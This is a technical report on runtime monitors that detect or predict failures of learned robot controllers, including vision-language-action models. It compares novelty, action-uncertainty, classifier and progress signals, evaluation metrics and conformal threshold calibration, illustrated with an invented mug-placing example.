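# Combining several weak safety signals in runtime monitors for learned robot controllers

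## What a runtime monitor for a learned robot controller does

A runtime monitor is software that runs beside a robot's controller, estimates throughout a task whether the robot is failing or about to fail, and triggers an intervention when failure looks likely. The learned controllers covered here are neural networks, called policies, that turn camera images and other sensor readings directly into movements. A policy that builds on a vision-language model, and so takes a written instruction along with the images, is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

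Conventional robots mostly follow rules that people wrote, and they work in closed spaces where an emergency stop button handles most problems. Kojima, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control*, contrast them with robots that learn their behaviour statistically from data and that developers want to use near people in homes, cafés and care work. The survey places runtime monitoring among the measures that apply after deployment and before an accident. Designers combine several measurements because no single one reliably separates good attempts from bad ones.

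### The control loop, and how it fails

Suppose a robot arm at a kitchen counter has a blue mug and two coasters in view, and its instruction is "put the blue mug on the left coaster". The policy takes the current camera images and the instruction and outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements. The arm executes some or all of the chunk, and the policy then uses new images to produce the next one. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), the policy outputs H actions and the robot executes the first h (with h ≤ H) before the next query. One attempt from start to finish is a rollout.

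A monitor that reads its signals from the policy gets new values only when the policy is queried. In one simulated set-up in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026), each query produces a chunk of eight actions, and the arm executes twenty actions per second. The monitor therefore gets one new value every 400 milliseconds, or fifty in a 20-second rollout. Between queries, the arm acts on the observation from the last query. The policy needs about 54 milliseconds of computation per query, and the paper's monitor adds 0.12 milliseconds.

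In a normal rollout, the gripper closes on the mug, lifts it, carries it over and releases it above the left coaster. This can go wrong even when the software runs as written. Developers typically train a policy to imitate human demonstrations, and its outputs are dependable only in situations that resemble them. *SAFECAST* (2026) lists changes that can cause a policy that succeeds in a clean setting to fail: clutter, distractor objects, different lighting, unfamiliar-looking objects, a new starting position or a reworded instruction. Errors also compound. If the gripper arrives a centimetre off, the next image shows a position that no demonstrator produced, the next chunk is a little worse, and the error keeps growing until the mug ends up on the floor.

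The robot can fail at the mug task in two ways that matter for the rest of this report. In a fumble, the gripper catches the rim, the mug tilts, the arm backs off and tries again from a bad angle, and successive action chunks contradict each other. In a confident error, the arm picks up the blue mug and sets it down on the right coaster. The motion is smooth, the plans agree from one query to the next, and every image looks familiar. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, divides failures in much the same way, into erratic behaviour and behaviour that is consistent over time but does not advance the task.

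How often each kind of failure occurs depends heavily on the robot and the tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues had a Gemini model label failures from video. Among 1,258 failures of the VLA GR00T in a varied simulated benchmark, the robot went for the wrong object in 37% and the wrong destination in another 12%. Among 254 failures on a real arm with eight tabletop tasks, 57% were failed grasps, about 1% involved the wrong object, and none involved the wrong destination. A monitor that only recognises fumbling would look excellent on the real arm but poor on the simulated benchmark.

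### The monitoring problem

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, give a compact formal statement. Let τₜ be everything recorded up to time t: the observations and the actions so far. The monitor computes a score s(τₜ), a single number that tends to be higher when failure is nearer. It need not be a probability. Given a threshold δ, the first alarm time is

T = the smallest t for which s(τₜ) > δ,

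with T = ∞ if the score never crosses. The threshold may also vary over the rollout. One crossing is enough to flag the whole rollout, so with fifty values there are fifty chances to raise a false alarm.

Whether an alarm predicts a failure or detects one depends on when the failure began, which also has to be defined. Podolinsky and colleagues set the failure onset at the moment of an obvious mistake or, if there is none, at the point where a human operator would take over. An alarm at or before the onset counts as a prediction, and a later one counts as a detection. A detection comes too late to keep a mug from toppling, but it can still stop the arm from dragging the toppled mug across the counter.

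Predicting a failure requires different information from detecting one. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, point out that a scene can look normal even though the chunk about to run will ruin it. Their monitor, also called ReAP, therefore scores the present image and, separately, a forecast of the state that the proposed chunk will produce. Agia states that the monitor in the dissertation detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them.

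Other papers use the word "prediction" more loosely. Römer and colleagues describe their monitor, FIPER, as failure prediction in the sense that an alarm during a rollout forecasts how the rollout will end. When Liu and colleagues ran FIPER on the policy OpenVLA, its alarms came on average almost half a rollout after the onset of failure. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIPER, because Liu and colleagues had to improvise its action signal for OpenVLA and a vision-language model estimated the onsets. Still, reviewers need the onset times to tell whether a monitor described as "prediction" raises alarms before failures begin.

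### Measuring a monitor on ten rollouts

Suppose the arm attempts the mug task ten times, with 20 seconds per attempt. The monitor uses one score, which measures how unfamiliar the camera image is, and a threshold of 0.45. All the numbers are invented.

| Rollout | What happened | Failure onset | Peak score | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | – | 0.2 | none |
| 2 | Success | – | 0.3 | none |
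| 3 | Success, with a new cereal box in view | – | 0.7 | 5 s |
| 4 | Success | – | 0.3 | none |
| 5 | Success | – | 0.4 | none |
| 6 | Success | – | 0.2 | none |
| 7 | Mug slips from the gripper | 6 s | 0.9 | 4 s |
| 8 | Mug tips over on the coaster's edge | 10 s | 0.6 | 8 s |
| 9 | Arm hovers and never grasps | 7 s | 0.5 | 12 s |
| 10 | Mug placed neatly on the right coaster | 9 s | 0.3 | none |

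The detection rate is the share of failed rollouts with an alarm, 3 of 4, or 75%. Only rollouts 7 and 8 have an alarm by the onset, so the early detection rate is 50%. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts with an alarm, 1 of 6, or 17%.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful rollouts that raise no alarm, which here is (0.75 + 0.83) / 2 = 0.79. It weights successes and failures equally, even when their numbers differ. A monitor that never raises an alarm is right about six of these ten rollouts, so its plain accuracy is 0.60, but its balanced accuracy is 0.50.

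Detection time is the first alarm time as a fraction of the rollout, averaged over failures. Papers differ in how they treat missed failures. Römer and colleagues average over detected failures only, which gives (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.40. Liu and colleagues count a missed failure as 1, which gives 0.55. Liu and colleagues' convention is safer. If the monitor had also missed rollout 9, the average over detected failures would have improved to 0.30, while the average that includes misses would have worsened to 0.65. Bhardwaj and colleagues' design objective, a false-alarm rate plus a weighted detection time over detected failures, also has no penalty for a miss.

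Time-weighted accuracy, which Römer and colleagues proposed, puts the two concerns together. A detected failure earns 1 minus its detection time instead of a full point, and a missed failure earns nothing:

time-weighted accuracy = ½ × (average credit over failures + share of successes without an alarm).

Here the credits are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the result is ½ × (0.45 + 0.83) = 0.64.

Three bad monitors best illustrate the reason for the extra metric. The first waits until the last instant and checks whether the mug is on the left coaster, the second raises an alarm at the start of every rollout, and the third never raises an alarm.

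| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Detection time (a miss counts as 1) | Time-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.45 | 75% | 17% | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Check at the last instant | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Alarm at the start, always | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Never an alarm | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The last-instant check scores perfectly on balanced accuracy, although it fires too late to prevent anything, and the constant alarm scores perfectly on detection time. All three score 0.50 on time-weighted accuracy, so the baseline for that metric is 0.50 rather than zero. The practical ceiling is also below 1, because a monitor with no false alarms that fired exactly at each onset would score 0.80 on these rollouts. A score of 0.64 is therefore nearly halfway from useless to very good.

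Real monitors have both problems. In the tests by Liu and colleagues on ten simulated tasks, a monitor called Diff-DAgger caught 59 of 60 failures of the policy π₀ and raised its alarms 16% of the way into the rollout on average. But working backwards from the published figures with the formula above gives a false-alarm rate of about 93%, and its time-weighted accuracy was 0.45, lower than that of a monitor that never raises an alarm. FIPER on OpenVLA had the best balanced accuracy in its comparison, 0.81, but its detection time was 0.81 and its time-weighted accuracy only 0.56. ReAP warned earlier and reached a time-weighted accuracy of 0.70 there, but its balanced accuracy was lower, at 0.77, and the same arithmetic puts its false-alarm rate at roughly 27%, compared with 7% for FIPER.

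None of these metrics tells an operator how seriously to take an alarm, because that depends on how often the robot fails. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule for this. With failure frequency π, detection rate D and false-alarm rate F,

probability that an alarm is genuine = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

In the ten rollouts, π is 0.4 and the calculated share of alarms that are real is 75%, which matches the three out of four in the table. If the same monitor ran on a better policy that fails once in twenty attempts, that share would drop to 19%, and the rest of the alarms would interrupt a robot that was doing fine.

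### What makes a signal weak

A signal is weak when its values in failed and successful rollouts overlap, so that no threshold separates them. The unfamiliarity score above is weak in this sense. A threshold of 0.25 would catch the mug on the wrong coaster but raise false alarms in four of the six successes. A threshold of 0.75 would avoid a false alarm on the cereal box but catch only the slip. The values overlap because a harmless new box on the counter is unfamiliar and the wrong coaster is familiar.

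A signal can raise many false alarms even when there is a large gap between its average scores for failures and successes. Römer and colleagues tested a signal based on the distance between the current image and clusters of familiar images. It showed this gap but still raised an alarm in 76% of successful rollouts.

The usual measure of overlap is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, so random guessing gives 0.5. Bhardwaj and colleagues computed it on six real tasks, comparing individual moments instead of whole rollouts. A score for unfamiliar images had an AUROC of 0.82 when the robot put a knife in a bowl and 0.50 when it moved an open bag of candy. A score for disagreement among sampled actions stayed between 0.50 and 0.68 on all six tasks. Their own signal, an estimate of task progress, had an AUROC of 0.87 for stacking blocks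 but 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, worse than chance. In a separate test, after training only on other tasks, it reached 0.84 on the coffee beans. Each task had only twenty rollouts, so individual results are not very reliable, but nearly every signal they tried performed unevenly across tasks.

New tasks weaken signals further. Podolinsky and colleagues scored their monitor by its early detection rate, averaged over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Flagging rollouts at random from the start would score 20%. On a real robot arm, the monitor scored 48% on tasks it had trained on and 26% on tasks it had not.

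A designer with weak signals faces five choices, and the ten rollouts contain an example of each. The first is which signals to use. No threshold on image unfamiliarity will catch rollout 10 without causing too many false alarms, so the monitor needs another signal that detects when the mug is heading for the wrong coaster. The second is the threshold for each signal, since a threshold that misses fewer failures also raises more false alarms. The third is fusion, the rule that combines the signals into one decision. If any signal can raise the alarm, the monitor accumulates false alarms from all of them, whereas a rule that requires signals to agree will miss a failure that only one detects. The fourth is how the robot responds to an alarm. Four seconds into rollout 7 the gripper already holds the mug, and slowing down, asking a person and stopping immediately have different consequences.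 The last is how to test the monitor, which has to be done separately for each type of failure. The monitor in the table detects 75% of failures, but it would miss a mug on the wrong coaster every time the scene looked as familiar as it did in rollout 10.

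## Choosing the signals

Which signals a monitor needs depends on how the robot is likely to fail. The split into fumbles and confident errors is too coarse for this choice, and a designer can work with six situations instead:

- Erratic motion: successive plans contradict each other, and the gripper jitters or knocks the mug over.
- Stalling: the arm hovers or repeats itself without advancing the task, as in rollout 9.
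- Confident pursuit of the wrong goal: the arm moves smoothly toward the wrong coaster, as in rollout 10.
- Harmless novelty: something unfamiliar is in view, such as the cereal box in rollout 3, but the policy succeeds anyway. The monitor should not raise an alarm.
- Sensor fault: a camera shifts, goes dark or freezes, so the policy acts on a wrong picture.
- Breach of a physical constraint: the arm exceeds a limit on force, speed or reach, or comes too close to a person.

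### Novelty of the observation

A novelty signal measures how much the current observation differs from those in successful rollouts. Römer and colleagues compute theirs with random network distillation, which uses two neural networks. The target network g has random weights that never change. The predictor network f learns to reproduce the output of g on observations from successful rollouts. The score is the distance between the two outputs:

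s(O) = ‖f(O) − g(O)‖

Because g is an arbitrary function, f can match it only on inputs like those it was trained on, and the gap between their outputs widens on other inputs. Both networks take the policy's embedding of the image, which is the list of numbers that the policy's encoder compresses the image into. The encoder was trained together with the policy, so it tends to drop visual details that don't matter for the task. A version that used raw images did significantly worse. Fifty successful rollouts per simulated task, or ten per real one, were enough for training.

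*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a different novelty score, logpZO, in its framework FAIL-Detect. Xu and colleagues train a normalising flow, a network that gradually transforms observations from successful data into Gaussian noise. At runtime the flow maps the current observation O to a noise vector Z, and the score is ‖Z‖². The probability density of Z is proportional to exp(−½‖Z‖²), so a familiar observation should land where the density is fairly high and an unfamiliar one farther out. Computing the density of O itself would also require tracking how much the flow stretches or squeezes space, which is hard to estimate for inputs with many dimensions. In simulation, logpZO was the most accurate of nine scores in 10 of 16 comparisons.

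The main weakness of novelty signals is that they raise alarms for harmless novelty. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) had two simulated mobile robots close a box whose size and proportions differed from those in training. The policy still succeeded in 41% of attempts, but three scores based on the distance between embeddings raised an alarm in every success. Xu and colleagues found a similar problem on a real robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. When the towel started out crumpled or had a new colour, a score using thresholds set under ordinary conditions sometimes flagged every rollout. They add that many of the successful rollouts were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

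Novelty scores also transfer poorly to new tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained monitors on three of six simulated tasks and tested them on the other three, repeating this for all twenty possible splits. The AUROC over whole rollouts fell from 0.87 to 0.66 for random network distillation and from 0.90 to 0.63 for logpZO. A new task looks unfamiliar throughout, whether or not the robot succeeds.

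There is little evidence that a novelty signal detects sensor faults, although it seems the natural choice for them. Xu and colleagues raised a simulated camera by 10 cm mid-rollout to imitate a bump, and thresholds from undisturbed rollouts continued to work well. But the test measured whether scores separated failed from successful rollouts after the bump, not whether they detected the bump itself. A dark image would probably score high, whereas a frozen camera would probably score low because it would keep supplying a familiar image.

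### Uncertainty of the action

Many learned policies generate actions from random noise, so they can produce different action chunks for the same image. To get an uncertainty signal, the monitor samples a batch of chunks and measures how much they differ.

Variance is a misleading measure of disagreement when several actions are equally good. Suppose a cereal box stands between the gripper and the left coaster, and eight sampled chunks give the gripper's sideways position one step ahead, measured from the centre of the box. In the first case, four samples are at −10 cm and four at +10 cm, and both routes go safely around the box. In the second case, the samples are at −7, −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7 cm, and the middle ones hit the box. The variance is 100 cm² in the first case and 21 cm² in the second, so the safe case appears almost five times as uncertain.

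Römer and colleagues use entropy instead, which measures how widely the samples spread over separate cells of space and ignores how far apart the cells are. Their action-chunk entropy takes four steps:

1. Sample B chunks for the current observation. They used between 30 and 256, depending on the task.
2. For each future step i, work out where each chunk would put the gripper, and divide that region of space into cells of a fixed size.
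3. Count the share p_c of samples in each cell c and compute Eᵢ = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c.
4. Add up Eᵢ over all H steps of the chunk.

With cells 1 cm wide, the first case above has half its samples in each of two cells, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. The second has one sample in each of eight cells, which gives 3 bits, so the two cases are now ranked correctly. Handling each future step separately keeps the number of cells small, so a modest batch is enough.

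Entropy still rises somewhat with the number of good options, so four safe routes would give 2 bits. Römer and colleagues also warn that if the human demonstrators were inconsistent, the samples will vary in successful rollouts too, which raises the threshold and makes the monitor miss failures. Across their five tasks, action-chunk entropy detected 92% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 44%, compared with 89% and 55% for random network distillation. They summed each score over a window of recent queries and chose the window length separately for each.

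An alternative is to check whether the policy sticks to its plan. If a chunk has 16 actions and the robot executes 8 before the next query, the last 8 actions of the old chunk cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. Agia and colleagues call their measure STAC, for statistical temporal action consistency. At each query, STAC samples a batch of chunks, computes a statistical distance D between the old and new batches over the shared moments, and adds it to a running total:

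ηₜ = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₜ

Comparing whole batches matters because two single samples can differ by chance, with one going left of the box and the other right, even when the policy's overall plan has not changed.

In the box-closing task, where the failures were erratic, STAC detected 99% of them with a false-alarm rate of 6%. It also raised no alarm in 93% of the successful runs with unfamiliar boxes. When the policy failed in a consistent way, by stalling or drifting off course, STAC detected only 44% of the failures.

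Later tests were less favourable to STAC. Römer and colleagues measured detection rates of 9% for sorting blocks, 35% for stacking them and 49% for pushing a T-shaped object into place. They point out that when a policy commits to one of several good options, its plan changes abruptly although nothing is wrong. Such jumps in successful rollouts probably raise the threshold. They also replaced the running total with a sum over recent queries, and obtained a balanced accuracy of 0.71 on the pushing rollouts that Agia and colleagues had published. Agia and colleagues had reported more than 0.90 for that task. The running total may explain part of the difference, because it grows throughout a rollout and failed rollouts usually last longest. This improves accuracy but delays the alarms. In the simulated tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, STAC had an AUROC of 0.48, about the same as guessing.

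Measuring the smoothness of the planned path is a simpler way to check for jitter and requires no sampling. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, a smoothness score called SPARC ranked among the three most accurate in 7 of 16 comparisons, and STAC did in 6.

All of these signals probably miss a policy that is confidently wrong. If every sampled chunk moves the mug smoothly to the wrong coaster, the entropy is low and the plans agree. Some policies also don't provide the data a signal needs. OpenVLA outputs a single action per query, so STAC has no overlap between consecutive plans to compare.

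### Confidence from the policy's outputs and internal features

A policy's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute to produce an action, can contain information about failure that the action does not. SAFE, a detector that several papers use for comparison, trains a small classifier on these activations. For the policy π₀, Liu and colleagues average them over the planned actions in a chunk and over the ten steps in which the policy generates it. The classifier turns the resulting 1,024 numbers into one failure score.

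Unlike the novelty and uncertainty signals, SAFE needs failed rollouts for training. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained it on 300 failed and 300 successful rollouts, and its AUROC was 0.93, or 0.90 on tasks it had not trained on. The novelty scores transferred much less well in the same test. Liu and colleagues found weaker transfer for SAFE with OpenVLA, where its balanced accuracy was 0.65 on three tasks held out of training.

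The training labels affect when such a classifier raises its alarms. Labeling every moment of a failed rollout as a failure includes early images in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Liu and colleagues compared this with a label that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed rollout. On OpenVLA, the rising label moved SAFE's average detection time from 0.93 to 0.64 of the way through the rollout, but lowered balanced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.69.

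A policy can also output its own confidence. Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *LM-X*, describe a VLA that predicts a variance σ² alongside each part of its action output. If v is the policy's prediction and u the correct value from the training data, the training loss for that part is

(v − u)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

A large σ² reduces the penalty for an error but increases the second term. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the typical squared error in similar situations, so the policy learns to output large variances where it tends to be wrong.

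In tests on seven real tasks, Lou and colleagues treated a sharp rise in the variance as a warning, with a threshold that gave false alarms in 10% of successful rollouts. The warning came 1.54 seconds before failure on average, although they had only ten failures per task. They note that the variance does not distinguish a policy's lack of knowledge from ordinary unpredictability and does not certify safety in unfamiliar scenes. The variance also describes how reliably the policy reproduces the expected movement, and a policy that has misread the instruction can reliably reproduce the wrong one.

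### Predicted intent

The word "intent" can refer to three different predictions, and each can be wrong for its own reasons.

One signal is the system's estimate of what the user wants, based on the instruction, a gesture, gaze or decoded brain signals. For example, it might assign a 90% probability to the left coaster and 10% to the right. The estimate is wrong when the system misunderstands the person.

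Another signal is a forecast of where a nearby person will move. For example, the system forecasts the path of a person's hand and scores the risk of contact by the smallest predicted distance between the hand and the gripper over the next second. The forecast is wrong when the person does something unexpected, and it does not indicate whether the robot is doing the right task.

The third signal is what the policy is about to do. The VLA of Lou and colleagues outputs the whole sequence of actions up to its next intended event, a meaningful step such as closing the gripper on an object or reaching the position for an insertion. The prediction covers up to 60 time steps, twice the length of the policy's action chunk, which was long enough to include the next event in more than 86% of the training samples.

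The policy's prediction of its next event can help separate two kinds of error. If the predicted event leads to the wrong object, the policy has probably chosen the wrong subgoal. If the event is right but the short-term actions diverge from it, the policy is probably executing a good plan badly. Lou and colleagues describe these interpretations as hypotheses. They measured how accurate the prediction is but did not test whether it can detect failures.

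To detect a wrong goal, the monitor has to predict both what the policy is about to do and what the user wants. Suppose the coasters are 30 cm apart, the user wants the mug on the left one, and the policy is predicted to release it above the right one. The score could be the distance from the predicted release point to the coaster that the user most likely wants. In rollout 10, it would be 30 cm while the mug was still in the air, far above a threshold of, say, 5 cm. The two predictions should come from separate sources, because if the same language model turns "left" into "right" for both the policy and the monitor, the score will be close to zero even though the goal is wrong.

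### Visual failure detectors and forecasts of risk

A visual failure detector looks for signs of failure in camera images, such as a tipped mug. The detector in ReAP passes the images through a large pretrained vision network, compresses the result into a short list of numbers z, and converts z into a risk between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues trained it on successful and failed rollouts, using the rising label described above for the failures.

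The detector does not use the policy's activations, so it can monitor a different policy without changes to its design. When Liu and colleagues trained and calibrated the whole ReAP monitor on OpenVLA and then used it on π₀, its time-weighted accuracy was 0.75, compared with 0.78 for a monitor trained on π₀ itself. New tasks were harder, and balanced accuracy on three of them was 0.68, only slightly better than that of the competing methods.

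The other half of ReAP evaluates the action chunk before the robot executes it:

1. The predictor takes the current z and the first ten actions of the chunk.
2. It estimates what z will be after those actions.
3. The detector's final layer converts this estimate into a future risk.

To check that the predictor uses the actions, Liu and colleagues replaced each action chunk with one from another rollout of the same task. Time-weighted accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.62. When they retrained the predictor with all actions set to zero, accuracy fell to 0.52, barely above the 0.50 of a monitor that never raises an alarm. Predicting ten steps ahead worked slightly better than predicting twenty or thirty.

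Both halves depend on the failures in the training data. A mug on the wrong coaster looks like a completed task unless the training rollouts included that error and the image shows which coaster was right. ReAP takes images and actions as input, but not the instruction. If the instruction can name either coaster, the same final image is a success in one rollout and a failure in another, and no amount of training will let ReAP tell them apart.

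### Task progress

A progress signal estimates how much of the task the robot has completed and compares it with the elapsed time. This should catch a stalled arm, which other signals tend to miss because its plans are consistent and its surroundings are familiar.

One option is to ask a general vision-language model whether the robot is failing. Agia and colleagues give the model a task description, the video so far, the elapsed time and the time limit. Given only the current image, OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged every rollout in the box-closing task, even the successes. It detected 77% of the erratic failures in that task when given the video, with a false-alarm rate of 9%. It was better at recognising stalls and drifting, which are easier to see. Responses took 14 seconds on average. Agia and colleagues argue that this delay is acceptable for a stalled robot, which rarely needs immediate intervention.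 The argument is weaker for a robot that is still moving, such as one carrying a hot drink to the wrong person.

Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate progress from the policy's own activations. They label each moment of a successful demonstration with the fraction of time remaining, which falls from 1 to 0, and fit a linear function w·z + b that predicts this fraction from the activations z. If successful rollouts last μ seconds on average, the score at time t is

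s = (w·z + b) − (1 − t/μ)

Suppose the mug task normally takes 20 seconds. After 10 seconds, half the time should remain. If the gripper is still hovering above the mug and the probe estimates that 0.9 of the task remains, the score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The longer the arm hovers, the higher the score. A robot that works faster than usual gets a negative score and doesn't trigger an alarm.

The probe needs no failed rollouts, and its AUROC was about 0.79 over six simulated tasks and 0.78 over six real ones. Because it measures delay, it may raise a false alarm when a slow rollout is about to succeed, for example after a second attempt at a grasp. It would also probably miss rollout 10, which stayed on schedule but went to the wrong coaster.

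LM-X includes a progress estimate trained on failures as well as successes. In one sorting task, the estimate dropped as soon as the robot abandoned a yellow object it had been about to grasp, then recovered as the robot completed the remaining placements. A drop like this can reveal a setback before the robot is noticeably behind schedule.

### What the signals cost to run

Liu and colleagues timed the main methods on the same graphics processor with the policy π₀.₅. For methods that need the policy's output, the time includes running the policy.

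| Method | What it reads | Needs failed rollouts for training | Time per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP, image detector | Images | Yes | 9.7 ms |
| SAFE | Policy activations | Yes | 67.0 ms |
| logpZO | Policy activations | No | 76.7 ms |
| ReAP, predictor | Images and planned actions | Yes | 81.2 ms |
| Random network distillation | Policy activations | No | 82.8 ms |
| STAC | Repeated action samples | No | 223.9 ms |
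| FIPER (novelty and entropy) | Policy activations and repeated action samples | No | 224.7 ms |
| Diff-DAgger | The policy's training loss on its own actions | No | 775.5 ms |

The policy alone took 67.1 ms, so SAFE adds almost nothing, ReAP's predictor adds 14 ms, and the methods that draw 32 action chunks add about 157 ms. The image detector is the only one in the table that does not have to wait for the policy. On the real robot, Liu and colleagues ran it on a separate consumer graphics card, where it could process new images between policy queries. In a separate comparison, RoboMeter, a model that estimates progress from video, took 109 ms and was no more accurate than the image detector.

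Published times for the same signal can differ greatly. Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per step for STAC with 256 samples, so they left it out of their real-robot tests. Bhardwaj and colleagues list 0.4 ms, which is far too short to include sampling the actions. A reviewer should therefore ask how many samples a published time is based on and whether it includes drawing them.

Whether a monitor's delay matters depends on the control loop. If the robot queries its policy every 400 ms, as in the simulated set-up of Podolinsky and colleagues, a monitor that takes 224 ms can finish before the next query, but one that takes 775 ms cannot. If a vision-language model takes 14 seconds to respond, the robot queries its policy 35 more times in the meantime.

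### Matching signals to failures

In the table below, M marks a measured result and I marks an inference from how the signal works. Nearly all the measured values come from Agia and colleagues, who tested erratic failures separately from consistent ones. They did not separate stalling from pursuing the wrong goal, so those two columns share the same measurements.

| Signal | Erratic motion | Stalling | Wrong goal | Harmless novelty | Sensor fault | Physical constraint |
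|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation novelty | M: catches 94–100% | I: misses | I: misses | M: false alarm every time | I: catches a dark image, misses a frozen one | I: misses |
| Action-chunk entropy | I: catches | I: misses | I: misses | M: lower average score than for failures | I: unclear | I: misses |
| Temporal consistency (STAC) | M: catches 99% | M: catches 44% | M: catches 44% | M: 7% false alarms | I: may catch a frozen image | I: misses |
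| Trained failure classifiers (SAFE, ReAP) | I: catches if in training data | I: catches if in training data | I: catches only if the classifier can tell which goal is right | I: some false alarms | I: misses unless in training data | I: misses most |
| Policy's next event compared with the user's goal | I: catches some | I: misses | I: catches | I: few false alarms | I: misses | I: misses |
| Forecast of a person's path | I: misses | I: misses | I: misses | I: few false alarms | I: misses | I: catches an approaching person |
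| Vision-language model on video | M: catches 77% | M: catches most | M: catches most | M: 5% false alarms | I: catches obvious faults | I: usually too slow |
| Progress probe | I: catches if it causes delay | I: catches | I: misses | I: some false alarms | I: unclear | I: misses |

The entry for entropy and harmless novelty comes from Römer and colleagues, who compared average scores but did not count false alarms separately for this situation. The novelty figure for erratic motion is less impressive than it looks, because the same scores flagged every rollout with an unfamiliar box. The entry for STAC and a frozen image is based on a guess about how the policy would behave. If the image never changes, each new chunk may restart a movement the arm has already half completed, and consecutive plans would be inconsistent.

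The last two columns contain no measurements. A learned signal is probably unsuitable for physical constraints anyway. The robot can compare its measured force, speed and position with fixed limits, and this check works even when the scene is familiar and the policy is confident. Sensor faults also call for a direct check, such as whether the camera's images are still changing while the arm moves.

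When choosing a second signal, a designer should prefer one that misses different failures over one that is slightly better on its own. If two signals are in use and either can raise the alarm,

share of failures missed = (share that A misses) × (share of those that B also misses).

A second signal improves detection only by catching failures that the first one misses, so its overall detection rate can be a poor guide to its value. Suppose signal A catches 70 out of 100 failures. Signal B also catches 70, but A already catches 67 of those, so A and B together catch 73. Signal C catches only 50, but 24 of them are among the 30 that A misses, so A and C together catch 94. C is the better signal to add to A, provided that it does not add too many false alarms.

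STAC and the vision-language model complement each other. STAC alone caught 44% of the consistent failures. Adding the vision-language model raised that to 93% and increased the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. The two halves of ReAP also catch partly different failures. By contrast, combining random network distillation with logpZO gives two measures of the same thing, and both are likely to miss a robot moving a mug to the wrong coaster.

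The best combination of signals depends on which failures the robot has had. In Podolinsky and colleagues' simulated benchmark, the robot often chose the wrong object or destination, so a monitor needs a signal that compares the policy's goal with the instruction. Their real arm mostly failed at grasping, where it would be better to start with a visual detector for missed grasps and a progress signal for repeated attempts.

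## Setting a threshold for each signal

Raw scores from different signals are not comparable. Action-chunk entropy is measured in bits, random network distillation gives a distance between two network outputs, and STAC's running total grows throughout the rollout. Designers therefore give each signal its own threshold and choose all the thresholds to meet the same target, for example a false alarm in at most 10% of successful rollouts. When Römer and colleagues compare signals, they also divide each score by its threshold, so that 1 is the alarm level for every signal.

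Designers usually set the thresholds using only successful rollouts. Römer and colleagues point out that provoking failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that failures are too varied for a labelled collection to cover. The drawback is that the designer can control only the false-alarm rate, and the calibration doesn't measure the resulting detection rate.

### Conformal calibration on the highest score

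One crossing is enough to flag a rollout, so what matters in a successful rollout is its highest score. Conformal calibration turns these peaks into a threshold:

1. Collect N successful rollouts that the monitor has not trained on.
2. Record the highest score in each.
3. Sort the N peaks from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a target false-alarm rate α and compute k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
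5. Use the k-th smallest peak as the threshold.

With 50 rollouts and a target of 10%, the threshold is the 46th smallest peak, because 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, which rounds up to 46. Four calibration peaks lie above the threshold.

A new successful rollout adds a 51st peak. If all 51 rollouts come from the same conditions, the new peak is equally likely to take any of the 51 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is 5/51, or 9.8%. This holds for any distribution of scores. The formal requirement is that the rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

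With 10 rollouts, no finite threshold can guarantee a 5% target. The formula gives 11 × 0.95 = 10.45, which rounds up to the 11th smallest peak, but there are only ten. Even the highest peak is too low, because a new success exceeds it with probability 1/11, or about 9%. In general, α must be at least 1/(N + 1), so a 5% target needs at least 19 rollouts and a 1% target needs at least 99. With exactly that many, the threshold is the highest peak in the set, so a single unusual rollout can determine it.

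In the mug task, the six successful rollouts had peaks of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. A target of 30% sets the threshold at the fifth smallest peak, 0.4, which detects three of the four failures. A target of 15% sets it at the sixth, 0.7, which comes from the rollout with the cereal box. That threshold detects only the slipping mug.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies this procedure to surgical tasks such as picking up a needle. The score measures how poorly the camera image a few steps later fits a model trained on successful demonstrations. With the wrist camera, the main model detected 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful attempts. The averages over four training runs were 93.4% and 4.7%.

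Some variation of this kind comes from the calibration set itself. The 9.8% in the example is an average over all the sets of 50 rollouts that a designer might have collected. By the same argument about ranks, the true false-alarm rate is between about 4% and 17% for nine in ten of those sets.

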